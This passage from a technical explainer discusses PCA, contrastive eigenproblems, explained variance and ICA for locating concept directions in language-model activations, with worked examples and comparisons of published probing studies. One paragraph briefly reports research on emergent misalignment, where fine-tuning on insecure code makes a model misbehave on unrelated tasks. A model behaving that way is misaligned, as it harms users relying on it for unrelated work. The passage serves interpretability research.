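PCA finds a component without labels, but it doesn't determine which end of the component (its sign) means "more of the concept". The three methods below use labels for that step. Xu and colleagues compare the average scores of texts with and without the concept. Ribeiro and colleagues take a majority vote over labelled examples, separately at each layer. For one of their TruthfulQA fits, Zou and colleagues used 25 labelled examples to choose both the sign and the best layer.

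A handful of labelled examples is enough to choose the sign of a good component, but a weak component needs more. If a component classifies 80% of examples correctly, a majority vote over five labelled examples gives the right sign 94% of the time. If it classifies only 60% correctly, five examples give the right sign 68% of the time, and 25 examples give it 85% of the time.

Burns and colleagues instead score both signs of the direction on the test set and report the higher accuracy. On 400 test questions, this raises the expected score for pure guessing only from 50% to about 52%. More seriously, it hides reversals, because a direction that is right 20% of the time counts as 80% accurate. Truth probes from early layers reverse this way on negated statements, so the sign should come from training or validation data and stay fixed during testing.

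### Which component carries the concept

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, checked how often the first component is the useful one. They built contrast pairs from nine datasets, recorded activations at layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, and classified the pairs with each of the first five components of the differences between paired activations. They did this at both the answer token and the full stop after it. The table shows the accuracy of the first component and of the best of the other four, with that component's number in brackets.

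| Dataset | Answer: first | Answer: best other | Full stop: first | Full stop: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1.00 | 0.57 (5th) | 0.56 | 0.94 (4th) |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.98 | 0.67 (5th) | 0.99 | 0.61 (5th) |
| Cities | 0.99 | 0.63 (2nd) | 0.51 | 0.97 (2nd) |
| Amazon reviews | 0.94 | 0.54 (5th) | 0.53 | 0.92 (2nd) |
| IMDB reviews | 0.87 | 0.58 (2nd) | 0.87 | 0.53 (5th) |
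| EntailmentBank | 0.82 | 0.58 (4th) | 0.86 | 0.61 (3rd) |
| SNLI | 0.77 | 0.77 (3rd) | 0.81 | 0.67 (2nd) |
| COPA | 0.54 | 0.71 (2nd) | 0.49 | 0.65 (5th) |
| RTE | 0.49 | 0.68 (2nd) | 0.58 | 0.66 (2nd) |

The first component is the best or joint best on seven of the nine datasets at the answer token, but the best on only four at the full stop. For cities, comparisons and Amazon reviews, its accuracy drops to near chance at the full stop, although a later component still classifies over 90% of pairs correctly. Anyone who looked only at the first component would conclude that the model no longer represents the answer one token later. However, finding the later components requires labels, and picking the best of several weak components overstates how well it performs, which matters most for scores such as 0.65.

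The failure at the full stop follows from what PCA maximizes. Along any direction, the variance of a difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(x^+ - x^-) = \mathrm{Var}(x^+) + \mathrm{Var}(x^-) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x^+, x^-).$$

Suppose that along an irrelevant direction, each text's score has variance 100, and the scores of the two texts in a pair have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between the scores has variance $100 + 100 - 180 = 20$. Along the truth direction, suppose the scores have variance 4 and are exact opposites within each pair. The difference then has variance $4 + 4 + 8 = 16$. PCA on the differences therefore ranks the irrelevant direction first, even though subtraction removes most of the variance along it.

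Schouten and Bloem keep only the covariance term, which favors directions along which the two texts move in opposite ways. In the example, $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}$ is −180 for the irrelevant direction and +8 for truth, so truth ranks first. The directions are still eigenvectors, now of the matrix $-(X_+^\top X_- + X_-^\top X_+)$, where $X_+$ and $X_-$ hold the centered activations of the two sides. At the full stop, the first component scored 99% on cities, 93% on comparisons and 93% on Amazon reviews, while PCA scored 51%, 56% and 53%.

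Where the irrelevant variance at full stops comes from is less clear. Massive activations are one candidate, but the experiment didn't test this.

On COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, the first component's accuracy stays near chance even with the new method, for a different reason. Schouten and Bloem looked at the pairs with the most extreme scores and found that this component tracked sentiment. In a question about a host serving dinner, for example, "His guests went hungry" scored high and "His guests were gracious" scored low. Right and wrong answers in COPA often differ in sentiment as well as plausibility. The second component predicted the right answer 70% of the time.

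A second eigenvalue that also stands out from the rest, as it does for COPA, is a warning sign. On the Amazon reviews, where the method works well, the first eigenvalue is clearly larger than the others. Even then, you can't tell from an eigenvalue's size which concept the component tracks.

### PCA against directions fitted with labels

The largest comparison is *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which fitted directions for 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote the texts, with 144 training texts per concept. The test texts included hard cases, such as a word from the concept used in another sense. *AXBENCH* reports AUROC for detection. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean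 of the three ratings.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts only | 0.914 | not applicable |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PCA comes last at detecting concepts, well behind a classifier that only counts words. It steers about as well as the linear probe, but both steer far worse than the difference of means or prompting, which scored 0.894.

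Part of the result is explained by Wu and colleagues running PCA only on activations from texts that contain the concept, so the concept varied only in strength. Adding texts without the concept made no significant difference, so it was probably not the main source of variation in the full set either. Their LAT pairs activations at random, so by the identity above it should find nearly the same directions as PCA. It also scales the difference between paired activations to length 1, which limits the influence of outliers and may explain its somewhat better score. AxBench therefore shows that PCA on unmatched texts is a poor way to find a named concept, but it doesn't test PCA on matched pairs.

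*How well do truth probes generalise?* includes both kinds of PCA. It fitted about 1,500 truth probes in Llama-2-13b-chat, one for each combination of eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and tested each on every dataset. Probes were scored by recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. Methods that used labels did better on average, although most of the differences were small. Subtracting the mean activation over all answers to a question from each answer's activation improved PCA significantly. This subtraction serves the same purpose as matching.

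The probe that generalised best was a difference of means from layer 21, fitted on a topic-classification dataset. On average, it recovered 92.8% of the best probe's accuracy. This measure can make weak probes look better than they are. On a two-way dataset where the best probe reaches 65%, guessing gets 50%, which counts as recovering 77%.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared PCA with the difference of means on computer programs. They used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks, HumanEval and BigCodeBench. They used each direction to pick the one correct program out of four, where guessing gives 25%. They also varied the prompts, the tokens and the source of the training pairs, for a total of 576 configurations. The difference of means was the only choice that did better on both benchmarks. In one BigCodeBench configuration, it scored 69–72% across the four models and PCA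 scored 61–66%. In a HumanEval configuration, the ranges were closer, with 65–75% for the difference of means and 64–69% for PCA. If centering in their PCA removed part of the shift, a corrected version might narrow the gap.

The same study shows that closer matching doesn't always help. Ribeiro and colleagues made new pairs by adding a single bug to a correct program, changing almost nothing else. On BigCodeBench, PCA separated held-out pairs of this kind with 81% accuracy and the difference of means with 83%. When the same directions were used to choose among independently written programs, they scored 20%, below chance. Recognizing an altered copy of a program is evidently a different task from judging a new one, and neither method found a direction that worked for the second task from these pairs.

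PCA sometimes performs better than other methods. Xu and colleagues steered two models towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PCA raised multiple-choice accuracy from 51% to 63%, while the difference of means and a linear probe both reached 57%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the difference of means was slightly better than PCA, at 60% against 59%. Results from two models on one task are too little evidence to overturn the broader pattern.

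### When labels make PCA unnecessary

If every pair consists of a text with the concept and a text without it, the order within each pair is already a label. The mean of the differences then estimates $\delta$ directly, and its error shrinks as the number of pairs grows. PCA ignores this order and uses labels only at the end, to choose the sign of the direction.

This loss can make PCA return a noise direction instead of the concept. Suppose the concept shifts the activation by 1, and the noise has variance 4 along a perpendicular direction. PCA with random flips returns the noise direction, however many pairs there are, because 4 is greater than $1^2$. With 100 pairs, the mean difference has a noise variance of only $4/100 = 0.04$ along that direction, so the typical error is 0.2, which tilts the estimate by about 11 degrees.

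Using the labels also has a drawback, because the difference of means includes everything that consistently separates the two groups. If correct programs are also shorter, the direction captures length as well as correctness. PCA may leave length out if it varies little, but it may equally make length the first component. It is better to balance the nuisance variable in the data, as Burns and colleagues do with "Yes" and "No". Averaging over true and false texts then cancels the word's effect without PCA.

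For a single concept with trustworthy labels, the difference of means is the default. Logistic regression is the alternative when reading the concept accurately matters more than steering. PCA is worth running when there are no labels, or when the labels record human opinion and the goal is to find what the model represents. Because it returns several directions, it is also useful when one may not be enough. Schouten and Bloem took statements about cities in four versions, true and false, each with and without "not", and applied their covariance method to all the pairs among them. The first component separated true statements from false ones, the second tracked whether the statement would be true without the "not", and the third tracked whether the statement contained "not".

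## What explained variance shows and what it misses

Papers usually report PCA eigenvalues as percentages of the total variance. For example, the first ten components might explain 70% of it. These percentages show how the activations spread out, but not which component tracks a concept or how well a probe could read that concept.

### Summarizing the eigenvalues

Order the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_r$. The cumulative explained variance of the first $k$ components is

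$$V(k) = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}.$$

The number of components needed for a threshold, such as 70%, is the smallest $k$ for which $V(k)$ reaches it. The participation ratio summarizes all the eigenvalues without a threshold:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_r^2}.$$

It equals $r$ when all $r$ eigenvalues are the same and 1 when only one of them is above zero.

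If the eigenvalues are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the total variance is 8. The first component explains 50% of it, the first two explain 62.5% and the first three explain 75%, so reaching a 70% threshold takes three components. The participation ratio is $8^2/(16 + 4) = 3.2$.

The summaries can disagree badly, as the last row of this table shows.

| Eigenvalues | First component | Needed for 70% | Needed for 90% | Participation ratio |
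|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 3 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 50, then fifty 1s | 50% | 21 | 41 | 3.9 |

In the last row, the fifty small components hold half the variance, but the participation ratio gives them little weight because it squares the eigenvalues. If the first component holds a share $p$ of the variance, the ratio can't exceed $1/p^2$. So a single massive activation with 91% of the variance would keep the ratio below about 1.2, regardless of the other activations.

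The participation ratio is most useful for comparing similar sets of activations. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, applied it to a model before and after fine-tuning on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. They gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 prompts, each asking it to play a different character, and recorded the activation at the last token. In the final layer, fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the ratio by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than fine-tuning on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap was only about half a percentage point. Shifting all activations by the same vector or scaling them by the same factor doesn't change the ratio, so the drop means the variance became less evenly spread across directions. The ratio doesn't show which differences between characters shrank.

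### Whose variance is in the denominator

The percentage of variance a direction explains depends on which activations we include. In the four-review example, the sentiment direction explains 10% of the variance. If we keep only the two long reviews, it explains 100%, although neither the model nor the direction has changed.

Averaging changes the total variance in the same way. Suppose the activations at single tokens have a total variance of 100, and differences between the mean activations of a list of concepts account for 5 of it. If the first component of the concept means explains 60% of the variance among those means, the differences along it account for 3% of the variance over tokens. A reader who takes the 60% as a share of everything the model represents overstates it by a factor of twenty. The 38% that Poulis and colleagues reported for their negation-sensitive direction was likewise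 a share of only the truth-related variance.

Leaving out the centering step also changes the percentage. The mean of the four reviews is (5, 5), which has a squared length of 50 and points exactly along $u_1$. Without centering, $u_1$ accounts for $50 + 18 = 68$ of a total of $50 + 20 = 70$, or 97% instead of 90%. The increase comes from the position of the mean rather than from differences among the activations.

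Two formulas for the explained variance of a reconstruction are also in use. One divides the total squared error by the total squared distance from the mean and subtracts the result from 1. The other computes this ratio for each activation, averages the ratios, and subtracts the average from 1. Suppose two activations have squared distances of 100 and 1 from the mean, and squared errors of 5 and 0.5. The first formula gives $1 - 5.5/101 \approx 95\%$ explained, and the second gives $1 - (0.05 + 0.5)/2 \approx 73\%$. The second gives an activation close to the mean as much weight as one far away, so figures from two papers are directly comparable only if both used the same formula.

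### What noise would give

When there are few activations, a few components can explain a large share of the variance even if the data lacks the structure in question. Centered activations sum to zero, so any one of them follows from the others, and PCA can return at most $n-1$ components from $n$ activations. With two activations, the first component always explains 100% of the variance. Interpreting a percentage therefore requires comparing it with a null spectrum, the eigenvalues that data of the same size would have without that structure.

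The simplest null is isotropic Gaussian noise, which has the same variance in every direction. Suppose we draw 400 such points in 4,000 dimensions, with variance 1 along each. In the underlying distribution, all directions are equal, so 70% of the variance takes 2,800 of them. The sample looks quite different. Random-matrix theory (the Marchenko–Pastur law) puts its nonzero eigenvalues roughly between

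$$\left(\sqrt{d/n} - 1\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\sqrt{d/n} + 1\right)^2.$$

With $d/n = 10$, the nonzero sample eigenvalues run from about 4.7 to 17.3 and add up to about 4,000, so explaining 70% of the variance means reaching about 2,800. Even if every component had the largest eigenvalue, this would take $2{,}800/17.3 \approx 162$ components. Most eigenvalues are smaller, and the full distribution gives a number near 230, which is less than a tenth of the 2,800 components needed in the underlying distribution.

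The participation ratio shrinks in the same way. For isotropic noise it is about $nd/(n+d)$, or 364 here, while the true value is 4,000. Two ratios are therefore comparable only if they are computed from the same number of activations. Costa and Vicente did this by using the same characters for every version of the model.

If ten components hold 70% of the variance in 400 real activations, isotropic noise can't explain it. But this is a weak test, because a few coordinates of real activations have much higher variance than the rest. A stricter null shuffles each coordinate separately across the activations, which preserves the variance of every coordinate and destroys the correlations between them. If the spectrum is just as steep after the shuffle, the steepness comes from a few high-variance coordinates.

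When the rows are means over texts that express different emotions, one can build another null by sorting the same texts into random groups of the same sizes and averaging each group. These random averages also have a leading component, because texts differ along some directions more than others. Only the variance beyond what that component explains has to do with the emotions.

Clustering is a useful baseline for claims about how activations are built. An algorithm such as k-means sorts the activations into $k$ groups and replaces each activation with the mean of its group. In the four-review example, the long and short reviews form two groups with centered means (3, 3) and (−3, −3). Replacing each review with its group mean leaves a squared error of 2 per review, out of a squared length of 20, so the two groups explain 90% of the variance, the same as the first principal component.

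The means of $k$ groups lie in a space of at most $k-1$ dimensions, so $k$ groups never explain more variance in the data they were fitted on than the first $k-1$ principal components do. But they describe each activation much more compactly, with one group label instead of $k-1$ scores. Supporters of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) sometimes cite high explained variance as a sign that activations are sums of a few features. Clustering assumes only that each activation resembles one of $k$ examples. If it explains nearly as much variance as an SAE of similar size, then the SAE's explained variance is weak evidence that activations are sums of features.

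### A component with all the variance and none of the concept

Even when the top components explain clearly more variance than they would in noise, the concept can lie along a component that explains little. Suppose activations have two coordinates, $x$ and $y$. The $x$ coordinate is only noise, with variance 100. Half the texts have the concept, and the $y$ values average $+1$ in those texts and $-1$ in the rest. Within each group, $y$ is normally distributed with variance 0.25.

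The total variance along $y$ is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$, because the difference between the classes adds 1. So the first component is $x$, with $100/101.25 = 98.8\%$ of the variance. Its scores have the same distribution in both classes, so a probe on it does no better than chance. The second component is $y$, with the other 1.2%. A threshold at zero on this component classifies 97.7% of the texts correctly, because it lies two within-class standard deviations from each class mean.

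For a direction along which the class means differ by $\delta$ and the variance within each class is $\sigma^2$, the two quantities are

$$\text{variance} = \sigma^2 + \frac{\delta^2}{4}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve. More noise raises the variance and lowers the accuracy. A large gap between the classes raises both, which is why PCA sometimes succeeds. Knowing the variance alone says nothing about the accuracy, because any split between $\sigma^2$ and $\delta^2/4$ can produce it.

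Reconstructing this dataset from its first component alone preserves 98.8% of the variance but loses the concept completely.

### Features a network computes equally well

As in the toy case, the variance a feature explains in a trained network may not reflect how much the network uses it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) show this with a controlled experiment in *Representation biases*. They trained a small network to classify each input by two separate features, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network classified new inputs perfectly by both features, using a linear classifier on its last hidden layer. In that layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature about 5%.

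Adding more easy features pushes the hard one into later components. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the hard feature was whether a sum was odd or even. It appeared in the fifth component when there were three easy features and in the sixth when there were four. By then, someone who didn't already know the labels would hardly have seen it in a plot of the activations.

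Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned early end up with more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance but did not close it. Nonlinear features can also be computed in several ways, and a network that mixes these methods spreads the feature over more dimensions, with less variance in each. Features that are common in the training data gain variance as well.

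The bias toward easy features also distorts comparisons between models. A network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. These were mostly small networks with artificial inputs, although Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers. The experiment doesn't show where sentiment or truth will fall in a language model's spectrum, but it rules out using variance to measure how much a network relies on a feature, because both features mattered equally to the task.

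### What the leading components hold

The top components of a language model contain more than noise. Some of the evidence comes from the minority of SAE features that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied these dense features in Gemma 2 2B. Some tracked how far a token was from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, while others tracked parts of speech or how uncertain the model was about the next token. One class lay almost completely within the first principal components. In *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, Stolfo, Wu and Sachan (2025) also found that dense features align with the directions of greatest variance.

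Dense features reflect something in the activations rather than an accident of SAE training. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace that dense features span from the activations of one late layer and trained a new SAE on what was left, and very few dense features came back. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the dense ones reappeared.

These SAE features also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE can't give a feature a negative strength, so it needs two features to rebuild a component whose scores can be positive or negative.

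The formula for a rare concept's variance explains why PCA and SAEs might agree here. A feature that shifts the activation by $\delta$ on 30% of tokens adds $0.21\,\delta^2$ to the variance. The same shift on 0.1% of tokens adds about $0.001\,\delta^2$, roughly 200 times less. PCA on ordinary text therefore favors features that are relevant at almost every token, such as position. Some of these features affect the output. When Sun and colleagues removed certain dense directions, the model's uncertainty about the next token changed much more than when they removed random features. But a search for honesty or sarcasm in the same components may well find nothing. Whether a person can interpret a leading component is also a separate question from whether the model uses it.

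### Do concepts avoid the high-variance directions?

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, make the stronger claim that concepts are concentrated in low-variance directions. They tested 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 27 word-level concepts, such as male–female, country–capital and verb tenses. For each concept, they took pairs of words, ran each word through the model by itself, and averaged the differences between the paired words' final-layer activations.

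They then measured how each concept direction $v$ is spread over a set of eigenvectors $u_i$. The share of $v$ along $u_i$ is $(v^\top u_i)^2/\|v\|^2$. They added up these shares from the largest eigenvalue downward until they reached half of the concept direction, then recorded how much of the total variance those eigenvectors held. On average this was 92.6%, so half of a typical concept direction lay in the eigenvectors that hold the last 7.4% of the variance.

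That figure needs a baseline, because a random direction also appears to avoid the top eigenvectors. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, a random direction has on average 20% of its squared length along each eigenvector, so it reaches half its squared length midway through the third, after about 69% of the variance. In the 17 models, the average for random directions was 75.8%. The evidence that concepts lie in low-variance directions is therefore the gap between 92.6% and 75.8%.

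The gap between concepts and random directions varies a lot between models. It was clear in 14 of the 17 models and largest in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where concepts scored 99.7% and random directions 71.1%. In Llama-3.2-3B, both scored 77.1%. Concepts scored slightly lower than random directions in Llama-3.2-1B and much lower in OLMoE, at 62.0% against 73.6%. Acharya and colleagues describe all 17 models as showing the effect because another of their measures, a signed area, is negative in each, but it is also negative for random directions.

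Subtracting pairs could also produce the pattern by itself if what it cancels lies mostly in high-variance directions. To check this, Acharya and colleagues repeated the analysis with SAE features and with the weights of linear probes, neither of which involves subtracting pairs. Both gave results in the same direction, but the evidence from probes is weak. In Qwen2.5-3B, the signed area averaged −0.185 for probes, close to the −0.175 for random directions.

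The most important limit is the matrix from which the eigenvectors come. They are not principal components of activations. Acharya and colleagues computed them from the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary and has one row $\gamma(w)$ per token:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{w} \gamma(w)\,\gamma(w)^\top + \lambda I.$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens included, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The formula does not center the vectors, and it gives rare tokens the same weight as common ones. A direction has a large eigenvalue if the vocabulary's output vectors have large components along it, but activations may vary most along other directions.

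Sun and colleagues cite earlier work on directions that barely affect the unembedding matrix's output but account for a substantial part of the length of activations. Such a direction is at the very bottom of the unembedding spectrum and could be near the top of a PCA on activations. So the result doesn't show that the first components of activations miss these concepts. Testing that would require repeating the calculation with the activation covariance, which Acharya and colleagues say might give a different result.

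To test what the high-variance directions of this matrix do, Acharya and colleagues steered five models separately with the part of each concept direction along the top tenth of the eigenvectors and the part along the bottom tenth. In three of the models, the top part damaged predictions more. At one steering strength in Gemma-2-2b, it raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 4.8%, compared with 1.8% for the bottom part. Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B showed no such pattern.

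Probes trained to recognize parts of speech from either tenth scored 51–64%, far below the 78–86% reached by probes on all dimensions. The top tenth did better in six of eight models, but only by 2 to 5 percentage points. Grammatical information is evidently spread over the whole spectrum, with at most slightly more at the top, so "syntax shouts" overstates the difference.

### When 64 components seem to be enough

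One study appears to support the opposite view, that a few leading components hold nearly everything a probe needs. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate rhetorical questions from sincere ones in Twitter and Reddit posts. Models such as Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B have activations with several thousand dimensions, but reducing these to the first 64 principal components changed the AUROC of the difference-of-means probe by less than one percentage point.

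That is good evidence that one kind of probe loses little on this task. Yao and colleagues also use it to justify 64 components for logistic regression and support vector machines, but this doesn't follow. The difference of means weights each component by the gap between the class means along it. With balanced classes, that gap can't exceed twice the component's standard deviation, so low-variance components always get small weights, whereas logistic regression can give them large weights.

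Explained variance can be a poor guide to how well a component separates two classes. For example, suppose a high-variance component has a gap of 10 between the class means and a standard deviation of 10 within each class. A low-variance component has a gap of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two components are independent within each class.

| Probe | High-variance component only | Both components |
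|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 69% | 69% |
| Best linear probe | 69% | 98% |

The difference of means multiplies the first score by 10 and the second by 0.4, so the second hardly affects the total. Dropping the second score therefore doesn't make this probe less accurate, even though that score holds almost all the usable information. A fair test of truncation would also train logistic regression on the full activations, with regularization chosen on validation data, and check whether a probe using 64 components still matches it.

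As a second reason, Yao and colleagues argue that the 64th component explains well below 1% of the variance, so the later components together must explain only a minor fraction. But the 64th component's small share doesn't usefully limit that total, because there may be thousands of later components. The larger dataset had 3,200 training texts, so PCA could return up to 3,199 components. If each of the last 3,135 explained just 0.01% of the variance, together they would explain 31%.

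Pure noise would pass the same test. In the null with 400 points of noise in 4,000 dimensions, even the first component holds only 0.43% of the variance, and the first 64 together hold at most 28%. The smaller dataset is close to that case, with 384 training texts. The figure to report is $V(64)$, the share of variance held by the first 64 components together, which takes one line of code to compute from the eigenvalues.

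The components also depended heavily on the texts. Yao and colleagues compared each component from one dataset with the component of the same rank from the other, and the average cosine similarity was close to zero at every layer. A set of 64 components that suffices for questions on Twitter may therefore not work for questions on Reddit.

### Choosing a component by separation

PCA components can be useful for finding a concept even if ranking them by variance isn't. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for a direction that controls which language a model writes in. He fitted PCA to the final-token activations of 10,000–20,000 pairs of translated sentences and kept 150 components. He then chose the component with the largest Cohen's d, rather than the one with the most variance. Cohen's d is the difference between the two class means divided by the standard deviation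 within the classes. In the toy case above, it is 0 for the noise component and $2/0.5 = 4$ for the concept component, so this rule selects the concept component even though that component has only 1.2% of the variance.

The chosen directions had strong effects in seven models from four families. In Qwen 3.5-2B, at layer 18, steering from English to Chinese raised the share of Chinese characters from almost nothing to 99.4%, while a random direction of the same length raised it to only 2.7%. Steering from Chinese to English cut the share from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random direction left it at 86.6%. In some larger Qwen models, however, random directions also pushed the output noticeably towards English.

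The component outperformed the difference of means in one comparison. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering with the component produced Chinese 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for a difference-of-means direction that changed the activations by the same amount. For English, the rates were 47.5% and 25.2%. This comparison used only one model and a concept that separates the training texts very cleanly, so it doesn't outweigh the broader advantage of the difference of means.

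With few labels, the component that best separates the classes out of 150 can be one that does so only by chance. Cohen's d for a component unrelated to the concept still varies, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/n}$ for $n$ texts per class. With 20,000 texts per class, that is 0.01, and the largest of 150 chance values would be around 0.03, which is negligible. With 20 texts per class, it is 0.32, and the largest would be around 0.9, which many researchers would call a large effect. Researchers with a small dataset therefore have to select the component on one set of texts and evaluate it on another.

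### When removing the top components helps

Other researchers want to remove the component that Srivastav wanted to find. In *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025) built a fixed vector for each word and represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors. They ran PCA on the sentence averages and, following a 2018 proposal by Mu and Viswanath, discarded the top 1% of components (seven of 768). The table shows average scores with and without this step. The English score covers 56 benchmark datasets, and the other scores measure how well the vectors find a sentence's translation.

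| Task | Top components kept | Top components removed |
|---|---|---|
| English benchmark | 48.8 | 49.9 |
| English–German translation | 49.6 | 93.8 |
| English–Chinese translation | 39.2 | 88.6 |
| English–Japanese translation | 33.2 | 74.6 |

Removing the first two components greatly improves translation matching because they mostly separate the two languages. Wada and colleagues match translations by cosine similarity, which sums over all the components, so those with the most variance dominate. With the language components left in, a sentence tends to resemble other sentences in its own language more than its translation.

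In English alone, removing the top components gains about one point, and those components partly track style. Across 960 emails, scores on the first component had a correlation of −0.63 with people's ratings of formality, and the correlation for the second was 0.37. Formality is a distraction when comparing what two sentences mean, but a formality probe depends on it. Wada and colleagues note that removing the top components often harms classification.

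Removing top components is less necessary for a trained probe than for cosine similarity. The probe can give a distracting component a weight near zero or use it to correct the others, but once a component is deleted, no later probe can use it. Removal is therefore safest when no labels are available and inspection makes clear what the top components track.

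## Finding directions with ICA

ICA finds the directions whose scores have the least Gaussian distribution, regardless of the variance that PCA uses to rank them. A concept with 1% of the variance can therefore be as easy to find as one with 50%.

### Unmixing independent sources

The standard illustration is a room with two people talking at once and two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices, and the task is to recover the voices without knowing the weights. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, write the model as

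$$x = A s = s_1 a_1 + s_2 a_2 + \dots + s_d a_d.$$

We observe only $x$. The sources $s_i$ and the mixing matrix $A$, whose columns are the vectors $a_i$, are unknown. If $x$ is a centered activation, we can think of $s_i$ as the strength of concept $i$ and $a_i$ as the vector along which the model writes it. ICA uses the same sum that defines linear storage, but also assumes that the sources are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others. For two sources, this means $p(s_1, s_2) = p(s_1)\,p(s_2)$.

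Independence is stronger than zero correlation. Suppose a pair of numbers is equally likely to be (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Their correlation is zero, but if the first number is 1, the second must be 0. PCA scores are always uncorrelated on the data used to fit them, but can still depend on each other in this way.

The earlier "cat" and "happy" example shows what PCA can miss. The model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the two strengths vary independently, each with variance 1. The covariance matrix is then

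$$A A^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The first principal component is $(2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, which lies exactly halfway between the two writing vectors, and the second is at right angles to it. So PCA returns "cat plus happy" and "cat minus happy", and neither concept by itself. If ICA recovers $A$, it gives both sets of vectors we want. The columns of $A$ are the writing vectors, and the rows of $A^{-1}$ are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), the reading vectors from that example.

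### What whitening leaves to find

ICA begins by whitening the data, which means rotating it onto its principal components and dividing each score by its standard deviation:

$$z = \Lambda^{-1/2} V^\top (h - m).$$

Here $m$ is the mean activation, the columns of $V$ are the principal components, and $\Lambda$ holds their eigenvalues. In the four-review example, the scores were ±4.24 for length and ±1.41 for sentiment. Dividing each score by its component's standard deviation puts the reviews at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the corners of a square.

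The covariance of $z$ is the identity matrix, so the variance along any unit vector $u$ is $u^\top I u = 1$. Every direction is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, so PCA cannot rank directions or single out one set of perpendicular axes.

Whitening also reduces ICA to finding a rotation, because if the sources have variance 1, the whitened writing vectors are at right angles to each other, even if the original ones were not. For GPT-2 Small, with a width of 768, this cuts the number of unknowns from 589,824 to 294,528. With two sources, the only unknown is one angle. In the cat example that angle is 45 degrees, which is as far from the sources as the PCA axes can be.

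### Why the shape of the scores reveals the axes

By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. Mixing therefore makes scores more Gaussian, so ICA searches for the rotation that makes them least Gaussian.

Excess kurtosis is the simplest measure of the difference. For a score $y$ with mean 0 and variance 1, it is $E[y^4] - 3$, which is 0 for a Gaussian. For independent variables it follows two rules:

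$$\text{kurt}(y_1 + y_2) = \text{kurt}(y_1) + \text{kurt}(y_2), \qquad \text{kurt}(a y) = a^4\, \text{kurt}(y).$$

Take two independent sources with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak, heavy tails and an excess kurtosis of 3. A projection at angle $t$ to the first source has the score $s_1 \cos t + s_2 \sin t$, so its excess kurtosis is

$$3(\cos^4 t + \sin^4 t).$$

The excess kurtosis is 3 along either true axis, about 1.9 at 30 degrees from one, and 1.5 at 45 degrees. If the strengths of "cat" and "happy" follow this distribution, both PCA components have an excess kurtosis of 1.5, and rotating the whitened axes by 45 degrees raises both to 3. A direction that mixes $m$ such sources equally has an excess kurtosis of $3/m$, so in a space with hundreds of sources, scores along a random direction look almost Gaussian.

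The method fails if both sources are Gaussian. Their joint density is proportional to $e^{-(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the center, so the cloud of points looks the same after any rotation. ICA still works with one Gaussian source, because the other sources determine every axis but one, and the last must be perpendicular to them in the whitened space. If ten sources are Gaussian, ICA can still find the non-Gaussian ones, but the axes it returns for the ten Gaussian sources are arbitrary.

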